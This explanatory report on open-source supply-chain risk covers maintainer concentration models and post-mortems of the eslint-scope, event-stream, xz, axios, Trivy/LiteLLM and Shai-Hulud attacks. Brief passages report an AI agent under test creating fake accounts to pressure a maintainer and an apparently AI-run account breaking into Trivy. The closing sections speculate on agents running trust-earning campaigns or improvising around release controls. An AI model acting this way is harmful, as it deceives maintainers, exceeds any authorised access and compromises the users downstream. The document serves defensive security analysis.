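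### One person, several linked packages

The same person often maintains several packages, which a package-by-package count of maintainers doesn't show. Bressers found that about 900,000 maintainers owned npm's more than 4 million single-maintainer packages, an average of over four each. When someone who maintains several of these packages leaves, they all lose their only maintainer at once, and some may depend on one another.

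Only 59 people were the most active developer on at least one of the 100 most downloaded Rust packages in July 2020, according to *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2022). The paper models risk in Rust using the dependencies between projects on 1 January 2022 and the commits from the year before.

The model assumes that a package needs both active developers and working dependencies, and that more of one can only partly make up for less of the other. Schueller and Wachs express this with a production function, a formula that economists use to describe how inputs such as labour and capital combine. The probability that package i fails is

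F(i) = 1 − √(c × d),

where c is the share of its recent commits that came from developers who are still active, and d is the share of its direct dependencies that still work. If half of the contributions and two thirds of the dependencies remain, the package has a 1 − √(1/2 × 2/3), or about 42%, chance of failing. If either share drops to zero, failure is certain.

The simulation removes one developer and recalculates every package's chance of survival. The new values change d for the packages downstream, so it repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Schueller and Wachs illustrate this with four packages. Developer 2 is the only contributor to package 1 and makes a quarter of the commits to package 2. Packages 2 and 4 depend on package 1, and package 3 depends on packages 2 and 4. After developer 2 leaves, the chances of survival are as follows.

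| Package | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Round 1 affects only the packages that developer 2 worked on. Package 2 keeps three quarters of its contributions, and √0.75 is about 0.87. In round 2, packages 2 and 4 fail because their only dependency has failed. Package 3 fails in round 3, although developer 2 never worked on it and its own developer is still there.

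Schueller and Wachs removed each Rust developer in turn and weighted the damage by downloads, which gives the average risk to a randomly chosen download. Ten developers accounted for 43% of the total risk. To rank packages, they repeated the calculation with one package at a time made immune to failure and recorded how far the total risk fell. Ten packages accounted for 22% of these reductions. The ranking correlated only moderately (about 0.55) with the number of direct or indirect dependents, so counting dependents would have missed some important packages.

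The model probably overstates the damage from any single departure. It assumes that a package whose only recent contributor leaves is certain to fail, along with everything that depends on it alone. Real code keeps working for a while after its author leaves, and Avelino and colleagues found that 41% of abandoned projects recovered. The one-year window can also mislead, because someone who made the only correction to a finished package in 2021, however small, counts as its sole contributor. The ranking of developers and packages is probably more reliable than the predicted size of the cascades.

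In *Combining dependencies with commit information*, an internship project at Google, Liu also combined dependencies with authorship but treated shared authors quite differently from the Rust model. Liu ranks packages by how often a random walker, moving from each package to one of its dependencies, would visit them. Adding two-way links between packages with authors in common lets the walker leave those packages again, while a package whose author works on nothing else remains a dead end and rises in the ranking. An author's other packages therefore make a package look less isolated, whereas in the Rust model they make the author's departure worse. The Rust model seems better suited to burnout, because a person who quits open source altogether leaves all of their packages at once.

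### Where extra developers would help most

Schueller and Wachs then reran the simulation with one developer added to each of the top packages in a given ranking, to test where extra help would reduce risk most. They assumed that each new developer would make one commit per weekday and never leave. The table gives the reduction in total risk, averaged over programmes of every size from one developer up to the number shown.

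| Packages chosen by | 1 developer | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own risk ranking | 2.4% | 14.8% | 45.3% | 84.9% |
| Downloads | 1.0% | 6.5% | 43.7% | 83.4% |
| Direct and indirect dependents | 1.1% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 66.3% |
| GitHub stars | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.2% |
| Age | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 15.7% |
| Random choice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like, are a poor guide to where developers should be placed. This matters because donors are more likely to notice popular projects. Once there are a hundred developers to place, ranking packages by downloads works almost as well as using the full model, and download counts are much easier to obtain. The test somewhat favors both methods, because the risk score weights packages by downloads and the model's ranking comes from the same simulation used to evaluate it.

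The published equation also oddly adds the newcomer's work to the dependency term rather than to the remaining share of contributions. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a package whose only original contributor leaves still scores zero, however much help it has received. The comparison therefore leaves out the most obvious benefit of a second maintainer, having somebody left when the first one goes.

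### Do more maintainers make a package safer?

The evidence is mixed for the usual argument that more people means more review and less dependence on any one of them. *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024) found that each additional uploader (a person who had uploaded new versions) was associated with 19.7% higher odds of underproduction in its full model, which covered 2,299 Debian packages. Champion and Hill had expected the opposite. Having a declared team made no clear difference, and neither did a change of maintainer.

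This doesn't mean that extra uploaders harm a package. A package in trouble may attract them, and the study looked at one point in time, so it can't show which came first. Popularity may also attract uploaders, and it raises the underproduction score by definition. Other work suggests a benefit. Champion and Hill cite a PyPI study by Valiev and colleagues, in which projects with more contributors were more likely to survive, and projects under an organisation's account were 22% less likely to go dormant than those under an individual's. But in Avelino and colleagues' sample, projects that recovered from losing their key developers had slightly fewer developers at the time of the loss than those that did not recover.

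None of these studies measured break-ins, which are the strongest argument against adding maintainers. If every maintainer can publish alone, each new account gives an attacker another way in. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that in a given year each publisher has a 10% chance of leaving and a 1% chance of losing control of their account, with all these events independent.

| Who can publish | Chance that nobody can release a fix | Chance that an attacker can publish |
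|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 1% |
| Two people, either alone | 1% | 2% |
| Five people, any of them alone | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Two people, both must approve | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three people, any two must approve | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Adding a second publisher provides most of the gain in continuity. Going from two publishers to five adds almost nothing more, while the risk of a takeover rises to nearly five times that of a single maintainer. Requiring two publishers to approve each release fixes the takeover problem, but it makes a package with only two publishers more fragile than before, because releases stop if either one leaves. With three publishers and a two-person rule, a package has better continuity and a lower risk of takeover than it would with a single maintainer.

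Real departures and break-ins are not independent. Mozilla employed many of Rust's core developers and laid off a large number of them in the summer of 2020, and one convincing fake login page can fool several colleagues. The last row therefore looks better than it should. Three publishers are still safer than a single maintainer even when their risks overlap a fair amount, but not if all three share an employer that closes the project.

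Reviewing code doesn't require publishing rights. A project can invite many people to read proposed changes and look for undiscovered flaws, while only two or three accounts can publish releases. This provides most of the benefit of extra maintainers without giving attackers more publishing accounts to target, provided that the rights really are separate. If a build pipeline automatically publishes whatever enters the main branch, everyone who can accept a change can in effect publish it, and the project should count them as publishers too.

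## Attacks that go through a maintainer

An attacker can take over a maintainer's account or computer, or can earn the maintainer's trust and be given access. A takeover can succeed within days, but the real maintainer can still notice and object. Earning trust takes months or years, but the attacker ends up as a maintainer, so other people have little reason to question the releases.

### A reused password at eslint-scope

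ESLint checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and eslint-scope is one of its components. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), one maintainer had reused an npm password on several other sites and had not turned on two-factor authentication. The attacker presumably found the password in data leaked from one of those sites.

The attacker published the harmful version at 10:40 UTC. A user reported it 37 minutes later, and npm removed it at 12:37. The code collected npm access tokens from the computers that installed it. The greater danger was a second round of attacks, because each token could have let the attacker publish someone else's packages.

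npm first said that "a very small number" of packages and users were affected, according to its incident log, *Compromised version of eslint-scope published* (2018). It later estimated that about 4,500 accounts could have had tokens stolen but found no sign that anyone had misused them, according to Node Weekly's *A High Level Post Mortem of the eslint-scope Security Incident* (2018). npm finished cancelling all the older tokens at 18:42, so stolen tokens might still have worked for about six hours after the malicious version was removed. A search of the registry found no other malicious package with identical code, according to npm's *Community questions following the eslint security incident* (2018).

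### The axios takeover

JavaScript programs use the package axios to send requests over the web. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Google's report on the attack, give its usual downloads as over 100 million a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it. (Datadog gives only 3 million weekly downloads, which is probably a mistake, since Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* also has 100 million.)

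*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of the post-mortem by the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, who called the operation "extremely well co-ordinated". About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company approached Saayman. The attackers had built a convincing imitation of the company and tailored it to him. After gaining his trust, they got him to install a program that gave them remote control of his computer, which they used to obtain his npm credentials.

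Saayman had two-factor authentication turned on, and at first he couldn't explain how anyone had got in. A second login step protects well against an attacker who has only the password, but much less well against one who already controls the owner's computer.

The project had also set up its current release line to publish through an automated build pipeline. This didn't stop the attackers either, because anyone logged in as a maintainer could still publish by hand, as they did. Datadog points out that the registry's records showed the change from the pipeline to a personal account, so an automatic check could have caught it.

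The first harmful version of axios, 1.14.1, was published at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. The second, 0.30.4, followed at about 01:00 for projects still on the older release line. In 1.14.1 the attackers added a dependency whose install script put remote-control malware on Windows, macOS and Linux machines. They didn't change axios's own code. The stricter defaults in npm version 12 would normally have blocked that script, but they arrived only in July.

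Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication, according to Vectra AI's *Breaking down the axios supply chain incident*. Outside researchers noticed the problem by about 01:00, but the attackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete the warnings people posted there.

Another maintainer, who goes by DigitalBrainJS, began to respond at 01:38. The attackers had stolen the lead account, which nobody else on the axios project could overrule. DigitalBrainJS could not lock them out or stop them from undoing repairs, and had to ask npm to step in. npm took down both versions between 03:15 and 03:40 (reports differ on the exact time), roughly three hours after the attack began. Saayman did not respond publicly until 04:08.

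Huntress counted at least 135 machines that contacted the attackers' servers during those three hours. The true number is presumably much higher, because Huntress monitors only some of the world's computers. Trend Micro (2026) saw matching activity at organisations in many industries, including government, finance and healthcare. When Sophos published *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* (2026), it had no evidence that the attackers had done anything further with their access.

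OpenAI was among the organisations that ran the harmful version. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that one of the company's automated workflows ran it while holding access to the certificate used to sign its Mac apps. Someone who stole that certificate might have been able to pass off a fake app as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone accessed user data or changed the company's software. OpenAI replaced its certificates as a precaution and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

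Mistakes by the attackers also limited the damage. Datadog found that the Linux malware sent a list of folders and then crashed in the automated environments where many installations take place. The Windows malware was set to restart at each login but never began accepting commands, although the attackers could have replaced it with a working copy later.

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. The malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and some of the attack's infrastructure overlapped with that of the group's earlier operations. Sophos did its own analysis and judged it "highly likely" that a North Korean state-sponsored group was responsible.

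Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI. Saayman wrote that they had cloned the founder's likeness, and he compared their approach to an earlier campaign in which, according to Google, UNC1069 used AI to deceive people. This makes AI use plausible, but neither his account nor Google's report on axios contains evidence of it.

### How event-stream changed hands

In 2018, an attacker took control of event-stream, a JavaScript toolkit for handling streams of data, by offering to help maintain it, and didn't need to steal anything. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had 422 packages on npm and had lost interest in this one years earlier. In Changelog's interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise* (2018), he describes his maintenance as "basically ignoring it". Requests for support annoyed him, and he found it wearing to keep turning strangers away. When the attacker emailed to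 offer a few hours of work a week, it was the first real offer of help he had received, and he accepted eagerly.

Tarr defended the decision in his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018). He had shared publishing rights with others before without trouble. He also wrote that once the fun has gone, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". He wanted the people who depend on a package to pay its maintainers or, preferably, help maintain it.

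The security company Snyk reconstructed what happened next in *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). The newcomer, who used the name right9ctrl, began with a few harmless improvements. On 9 September they released a version of event-stream with a new dependency, which was harmless at first. On 5 October a new version of that dependency appeared with malicious code, and people who installed event-stream began to receive it.

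Snyk counted 3,931 packages that used event-stream, which was downloaded about 8 million times before the malicious code was discovered. The code did nothing on nearly all of the machines that received it, because the attacker had written it for a single target. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that it took effect only when developers at Copay, a bitcoin wallet, built their app. The attacker meant the infected app to steal the keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash.

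npm and BitPay, the wallet's maker, both reported that Copay versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 shipped with the malicious code, so Tarr's statement to Changelog that the attack had failed completely seems too generous. BitPay told customers not to open those versions and to move their money to new wallets. In a statement quoted in SC Magazine's *Hacker takes over JavaScript library, injects malware to steal Bitcoin*, the company had confirmed only that the code had shipped, which leaves open whether anyone lost money.

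On 29 October a developer reported that nodemon, a popular programming tool that relied on event-stream, was displaying a puzzling warning about an outdated function. Three weeks later another user, FallingSnow, suspected an attack. npm removed the code on 26 November, 52 days after its release. Snyk thinks the code would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning.

Like DigitalBrainJS at axios, Tarr knew about the problem but had no power to fix it. A few weeks after the handover, he had given up more than 300 old packages for the sake of his mental health. He had also removed his own rights to event-stream, since the newcomer seemed to be looking after it. He says he would have unpublished the bad version if he had still had access.

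### The long campaign against xz

xz is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for well over a decade as a volunteer. The programmer Russ Cox pieced together the attack from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and then sent more. In April 2022 other accounts began complaining on the mailing list about how slowly Collin worked, and they soon called for a new maintainer. Collin replied in June that his ability to care for the project had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues, and that it was "an unpaid hobby project". The complaints continued. By the end of the month he was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

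Cox thinks the complainers were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control, because many of their email addresses never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. (In July 2026, an AI agent under test used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer.) Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) calls the affair a systems problem and says Collin is not to blame. That seems right, because he gave more responsibility to someone who had done useful work for months, which is how healthy projects find new maintainers.

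Jia Tan's access grew in stages. By the end of 2022 they could change the source code directly, in March 2023 they made their first release, and in January 2024 they gained control of the project's web page. But according to Collin's page about the incident, *xz backdoor* (2024), Jia Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub. Collin kept control of the main website and the original code repositories, and he later moved the project's pages back there.

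On 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan released xz 5.6.0 with a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. On some Linux servers, it would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions (versions of the operating system packaged for users) had modified the remote login program OpenSSH to load a system library that relied on xz. The attack thus depended on a transitive dependency that OpenSSH's developers had not added.

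Debian put the new version into its unstable edition two days later, and Fedora shipped it in test editions. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to encourage the update, and another account that Cox considers suspicious did the same at Debian. In March, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a second maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign that Collin had bad intent, but the change would have put the attacker in a useful position for later attacks.

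Andres Freund, a developer who was testing the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. According to his comment in *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he was doing small speed tests and wanted little else running on the machine, but the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time on attempts that failed immediately. He noticed this processor use, not the slow login of the popular story. He traced it to xz's library and then remembered an odd error from his automated database tests a few weeks before. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

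Freund alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March, the same day Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the latest version. His public warning the next day, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), noted that few distributions had included the backdoored versions, mostly in pre-release editions. No break-in through the backdoor is known. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) notes that nobody saw the code the attacker intended to run. Collin published clean releases two months after the warning.

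Nobody has shown that AI was used in the attacks on eslint-scope, event-stream or xz. Jia Tan's campaign against xz started a year before ChatGPT was released. It required somebody to write useful code and keep up a false identity for more than two years, and the amount of skilled work involved probably limits how many such campaigns people can run. AI agents could make more of them possible if they can sustain that work over a long period.

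### Potential reach and confirmed harm

| Case | Access gained | Potential reach | Exposure window | How it came to light | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope, 2018 | One maintainer's npm account | Over 100,000 packages, counting direct development dependencies | 2 hours | A user's report | Up to 4,500 accounts exposed, no known misuse |
| event-stream, 2018 | Publishing rights, freely given | 3,931 packages | 52 days | A stray warning message | Code shipped in a bitcoin wallet, no confirmed theft |
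| xz, 2021–2024 | Rights to change code and make releases, freely given | Servers running several major Linux distributions | 33 days | Unrelated speed tests | No known break-in |
| axios, 2026 | Lead maintainer's computer and accounts | 174,000 packages, 100 million weekly downloads | 3 hours | Security researchers | At least 135 machines contacted the attackers |

To see why the harm was so much smaller than the reach, it helps to break the harm into parts:

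known victims = machines in reach × share that install the bad version in time × share where the code works × share the attacker exploits × share that anyone detects.

A small value for any of these shares makes the final number small, and the small share was a different one in each case.

The axios compromise did limited damage mainly because it lasted only about three hours. If axios's 100 million weekly downloads arrive at an even rate, about 1.8 million fell within that time. A compromise as long as event-stream's would have covered more than 740 million. The 1.8 million figure overstates the number of infected machines, since lockfiles and pinned versions kept many projects on older releases and some machines download the same package repeatedly. Faults in the Windows and Linux malware also reduced the share of machines where the code worked.

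Most of event-stream's users escaped harm because the attacker was targeting one company's customers; time did little to protect them. As Snyk points out, the same access could have done far more damage. The narrow target also helped to hide the attack, because the code did nothing on almost every machine and so gave people very little to notice. The low harm per download is therefore poor evidence that anyone's defences worked.

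Linux distributions deliberately test new versions before giving them to most users, which held the xz backdoor back for a month. npm had no equivalent safeguard for a project that accepted new releases immediately. On 5 March, other developers accepted a change that stopped the system library from loading xz automatically. They didn't know that this mattered, but it would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested this prospect hurried the attacker. Early versions of the backdoor caused errors in other people's tests, and one of these errors gave Freund a clue.

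Luck played a much larger part in the outcome for event-stream and xz than for the eslint-scope and axios takeovers. Somebody reported the eslint-scope release within 37 minutes, and outside researchers caught the axios release about as quickly. If they hadn't, other people would probably have found both soon afterwards. In event-stream and xz, the harmful code came from a recognised maintainer, and it was discovered because one curious person looked into a side effect. Without Freund's speed tests, the xz backdoor could well have reached stable releases within weeks.

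These attacks may also have done more harm than has been confirmed. The axios malware deleted its own traces, so a developer who inspects the installed files afterwards finds nothing wrong, as UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* (2026) warns. Attackers can also use stolen credentials in a later attack that nobody traces back to the original one. Larsen and colleagues wrote that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after the axios attack and a separate series of attacks that same month. Both of the earned-trust attacks were discovered by accident, so a table of known attacks probably leaves out others like them.

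## Attacks that go through build systems and spread by themselves

A build pipeline that publishes releases automatically holds a registry credential while it runs much code written by other people, such as compilers, test tools and security scanners. If any of that code is malicious, it may be able to read the credential. An attacker could then use the credential to publish a release that users have little reason to doubt, because it has the same name and comes from the same project as earlier releases.

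In March 2026, attackers used the security scanner Trivy to reach LiteLLM, a Python package popular with AI developers. Since September 2025, self-spreading programs have moved between npm packages in a similar way, without anyone having to choose each victim.

### How one stolen credential leads to others

Suppose Carla publishes a popular package for reading spreadsheets, and her computer holds a token that lets her release new versions. She also uses a small tool that colours her test results. No published package depends on the tool, so its package reach is zero. An attacker who gets a malicious version of the tool onto Carla's computer can copy her token and publish a malicious version of the spreadsheet package. Some people who install that version also publish packages, and the attacker can copy their tokens and do the same with their packages.

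Harm therefore spreads through dependencies, from a package to the people who install it, and through credentials, from those people's machines to everything they can publish. Maintainer reach measures how much damage an attacker could do with Carla's account. But the registry's data doesn't show that an attacker could reach her account through the colouring tool, because registries don't record which tools their publishers use.

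Whether such an attack grows or dies out depends on how many further packages each compromised package leads to on average. Epidemiologists use a similar number, R, for the people infected by each patient. Here

R = n × s × k,

where n is the number of machines that install a harmful release before someone removes it, s is the share of them that hold a working publishing credential, and k is the average number of new packages that each credential opens up.

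To take invented figures, if 2,000 machines install each release, one in a thousand holds a credential, and each credential opens three packages, then R is 6. One compromised package leads to 6 more, then 36, then 216, for a total of 259 after three rounds. Now suppose that the registry removes each release ten times faster and n falls to 200. R drops to 0.6, and the attack fizzles out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, packages. Quick removal does more than protect the users of one package, since it can stop the whole process from growing. (Even a large outbreak slows down eventually, because more and more of the stolen credentials lead to packages that the attacker already controls.)

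### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their pipelines whenever their code changes, so it often runs in environments that contain valuable credentials.

Aqua Security's *Update* (2026) traces the attack back to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own automation and stole a privileged access token. (An account called hackerbot-claw, apparently run by an AI agent, broke into the project around the same time.) The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

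Starting at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, they used it to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4, and to tamper with two add-ons that run Trivy inside GitHub's pipeline service. Projects usually request an add-on by its version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags on the main add-on, and all seven on the other, to malicious code.

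A project that had used the same version for years could thus receive new code without changing anything. Pinning a version number works on npm but gave no protection here, because whoever controls a GitHub project can often move its version tags to different code. Aqua Security now advises people to pin a fingerprint computed from the code, which changes whenever the code does.

The malicious code in the add-ons ran before the real scan, which then finished as usual, so the results looked normal. Aqua Security says the team contained the attack at about 20:38, roughly three hours after it began. But it lists the malicious scanner as available until 21:42 and the main add-on as dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attackers changed it.

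On 22 March the attackers came back and put two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a service for distributing ready-to-run software. They also made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public. The company's commercial products were not affected because it builds them on a separate system and adopts open-source Trivy releases only after a delay and a review.

By then the attackers had what they needed to attack LiteLLM, which lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain how a scanner could expose its publishing credentials. Their pipeline installed the scanner, Trivy, without pinning a version. It also ran every step in one shared environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere. Trivy only needed to read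 LiteLLM's code, but anything that ran in its place could also read the credentials.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon after. They bypassed the project's pipeline, so the malicious code never appeared in its main repository. Both versions collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran them.

According to a timeline by the security company Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware after noticing at 11:48 that one of their systems had crashed. The malware had accidentally started copies of itself until the machine ran out of resources. The xz attack was also discovered through an unintended side effect. The attackers then flooded the public warning with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it, much as the axios attackers deleted warnings a week later.

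Accounts differ on how long the LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, whereas Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The longer figure fits the rest of the timeline better, because 40 minutes would mean that PyPI acted at about 11:20, before FutureSearch had found anything. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 without pinning its version to check whether they were affected.

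LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies and did not use the compromised releases, so its users were safe. But a developer who had never heard of LiteLLM could have installed it as a transitive dependency, for example through a framework for building AI agents.

### Which links are established

On 27 March attackers also published two malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes both the LiteLLM and the telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a wider campaign that also included an npm worm called CanisterWorm and an attack on KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx. The evidence for some of these links is weaker than for others.

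| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| February break-in at Trivy to the March releases | Aqua Security's investigation of its own systems | Established |
| Trivy to LiteLLM | PyPI's report, and the weaknesses LiteLLM found in its pipeline | Established for practical purposes, although LiteLLM calls it a "present understanding" |
| Trivy to telnyx | PyPI's report | Well supported, with less detail about the route |
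| Trivy to CanisterWorm and KICS | Datadog Security Labs' investigation, and a warning from Aqua Security that attackers were using stolen npm tokens | Probable |
| The whole campaign to the group TeamPCP | A name inside the malware, similarities to the group's earlier tools, and later criminal charges | Plausible, but not proved in court |

Aqua Security says the name in the malware could be a false flag. There is therefore stronger evidence for the attack's route than for who was behind it, and the route matters more to anyone protecting a pipeline.

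The number of victims is even less certain. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), the security company CloudSEK estimated that the March compromise of LiteLLM affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) puts the number of organisations compromised in all of TeamPCP's attacks at more than 1,000. Since the LiteLLM compromise was only one of those attacks, CloudSEK's higher figure is best read as a count of organisations that the malicious code could have reached.

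### LiteLLM's second compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, brought in outside investigators and paused its releases. It resumed on 30 March with a new pipeline that kept its steps separate. Less than seven months later, that pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version of LiteLLM.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake on 27 May, when the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal tool for managing AI coding agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

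An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The agents needed only enough access to propose code changes, but the tool held a token with the full rights of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This let the attacker get into every repository and collect more secrets from the automated systems, including two engineers' tokens.

Those two tokens were enough to publish a release because LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule earlier that week. Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. To publish fixes more often, the company had begun letting any two engineers release a version together. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

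A two-person rule gives strong protection only if an attacker has to break in twice. Here the same intrusion exposed both tokens, so the second approval added almost no protection. Jensen and Wang also note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the approval rule. They think the attacker chose the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious log entries. The stricter rule might therefore have made the attack easier to notice, but would not have prevented it.

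The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. Removing the Docker images took until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to them. A project that lets only a few people publish also needs to ensure that someone can withdraw a bad release in the middle of the night.

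The package was on PyPI for less than two hours, but the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Some machines probably downloaded it more than once. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz said this fitted a known pattern in which criminals run AI services at their victims' expense. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

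Most of the reforms made in March could not have prevented the second attack. Pinning Trivy and separating the scanner from the publishing step closed the route the first attackers had used, but the second attack began with a leaked key to a different tool, whose access to GitHub was broad enough to override the pipeline's protections.

Trivy and LiteLLM had also both known about the original leak and taken steps to deal with it. An incomplete clean-up is easy to mistake for a complete one. If an intruder has copied 50 credentials and a team has a 98% chance of correctly cancelling each one, the chance that it cancels all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The intruder would keep a way back in nearly two times out of three.

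In October LiteLLM responded more drastically, removing all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation. It assumed that the attacker had all of its credentials and began to cancel them. This takes a lot of work and is disruptive, but the company doesn't have to work out exactly what the attacker saw. Having fewer permanent secrets also makes the next clean-up easier. In November, according to LiteLLM's incident log, the project stopped relying on a stored key to sign its releases.

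### The Shai-Hulud worms

In the Trivy campaign, attackers used stolen credentials to reach other projects. Shai-Hulud, a family of worms (programs that spread by copying themselves), automates that process on npm. When one of these worms runs on a developer's machine, it searches for credentials and adds itself to any packages they can be used to publish.

The first wave began in September 2025, and GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages from npm. A second wave followed in November, and security companies' counts for it ranged from about 500 packages to about 800. Such counts can differ because some companies count packages while others count each malicious version, or because companies stop counting on different days. The registry's own count is usually the best, because the registry has a record of what it removed.

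In *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, Krebs (2026) links the worm to TeamPCP, which he describes as a data extortion group that put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools. In May 2026, someone published the source code of the worm's third version. Others could then copy it, so Shai-Hulud code in an attack was no longer good evidence of who had carried it out.

On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered an attack that became known as Mini Shai-Hulud. It produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM's incident log. One of the PyPI packages was the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. The attack crossed between the JavaScript and Python registries. A dependency map would show the two as almost entirely separate, but many developers and companies publish to both. That summer, attackers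 also compromised keyv and cacheable, two npm packages for storing and caching data.

Australian police announced the arrest of two alleged TeamPCP members on 27 August. The men, aged 21 and 23, face 14 charges between them. Attacks in the Shai-Hulud family continued after the arrests. On 8 October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported a malicious version of a package from the company Tensorlake. One case is not enough to tell whether the arrests reduced the number of attacks.

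GitHub responded to the first wave by shortening the life of npm's publishing tokens, and in December 2025 it cancelled the remaining older tokens, which had no expiry date. In the formula for R, this lowers s, the share of machines that hold a working credential, because a token forgotten on a laptop eventually stops working. The limits on install scripts in npm version 12 also help, but they don't stop code that runs when a program loads the package, like the code in the malicious Mistral release on PyPI.

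Mini Shai-Hulud still reached more than 170 npm packages five months after the old tokens were gone, though that is fewer than the first wave reached. Shorter-lived tokens may have helped, but the worms had also changed and defenders had learned what to look for, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of any single measure.

### How a worm differs from an AI agent

A conventional worm follows instructions that its author wrote in advance. It can test for conditions the author foresaw, such as whether a machine holds a certain kind of token, and act accordingly. When it meets something its instructions don't cover, it usually fails or moves on. It can still spread quickly without AI, as the Morris worm did in 1988 when it infected thousands of computers on the early internet.

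An AI agent can choose its next step after seeing what happened, and this difference from a worm is clearest when something goes wrong. In October, the intruder at LiteLLM first tried to change the project's release process through a normal-looking proposal, but couldn't get the required approval. The intruder then used the owner's token to override the restriction, and went back to quieter methods for the release itself. A skilled person or a sufficiently capable agent can improvise in this way, but a worm could have done so only if its author had anticipated LiteLLM's particular rules.

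Malware can also use AI without being an agent itself. For example, some attackers have used AI tools already installed on victims' computers to search for valuable files.

An attack's speed is poor evidence that AI was involved. Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of packages because many developers' machines held credentials that a simple program could find and use. AI agents would help attackers most where fixed instructions fail, such as when a project has unusual release rules or a credential's use isn't obvious.

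## What AI agents have done to open-source projects

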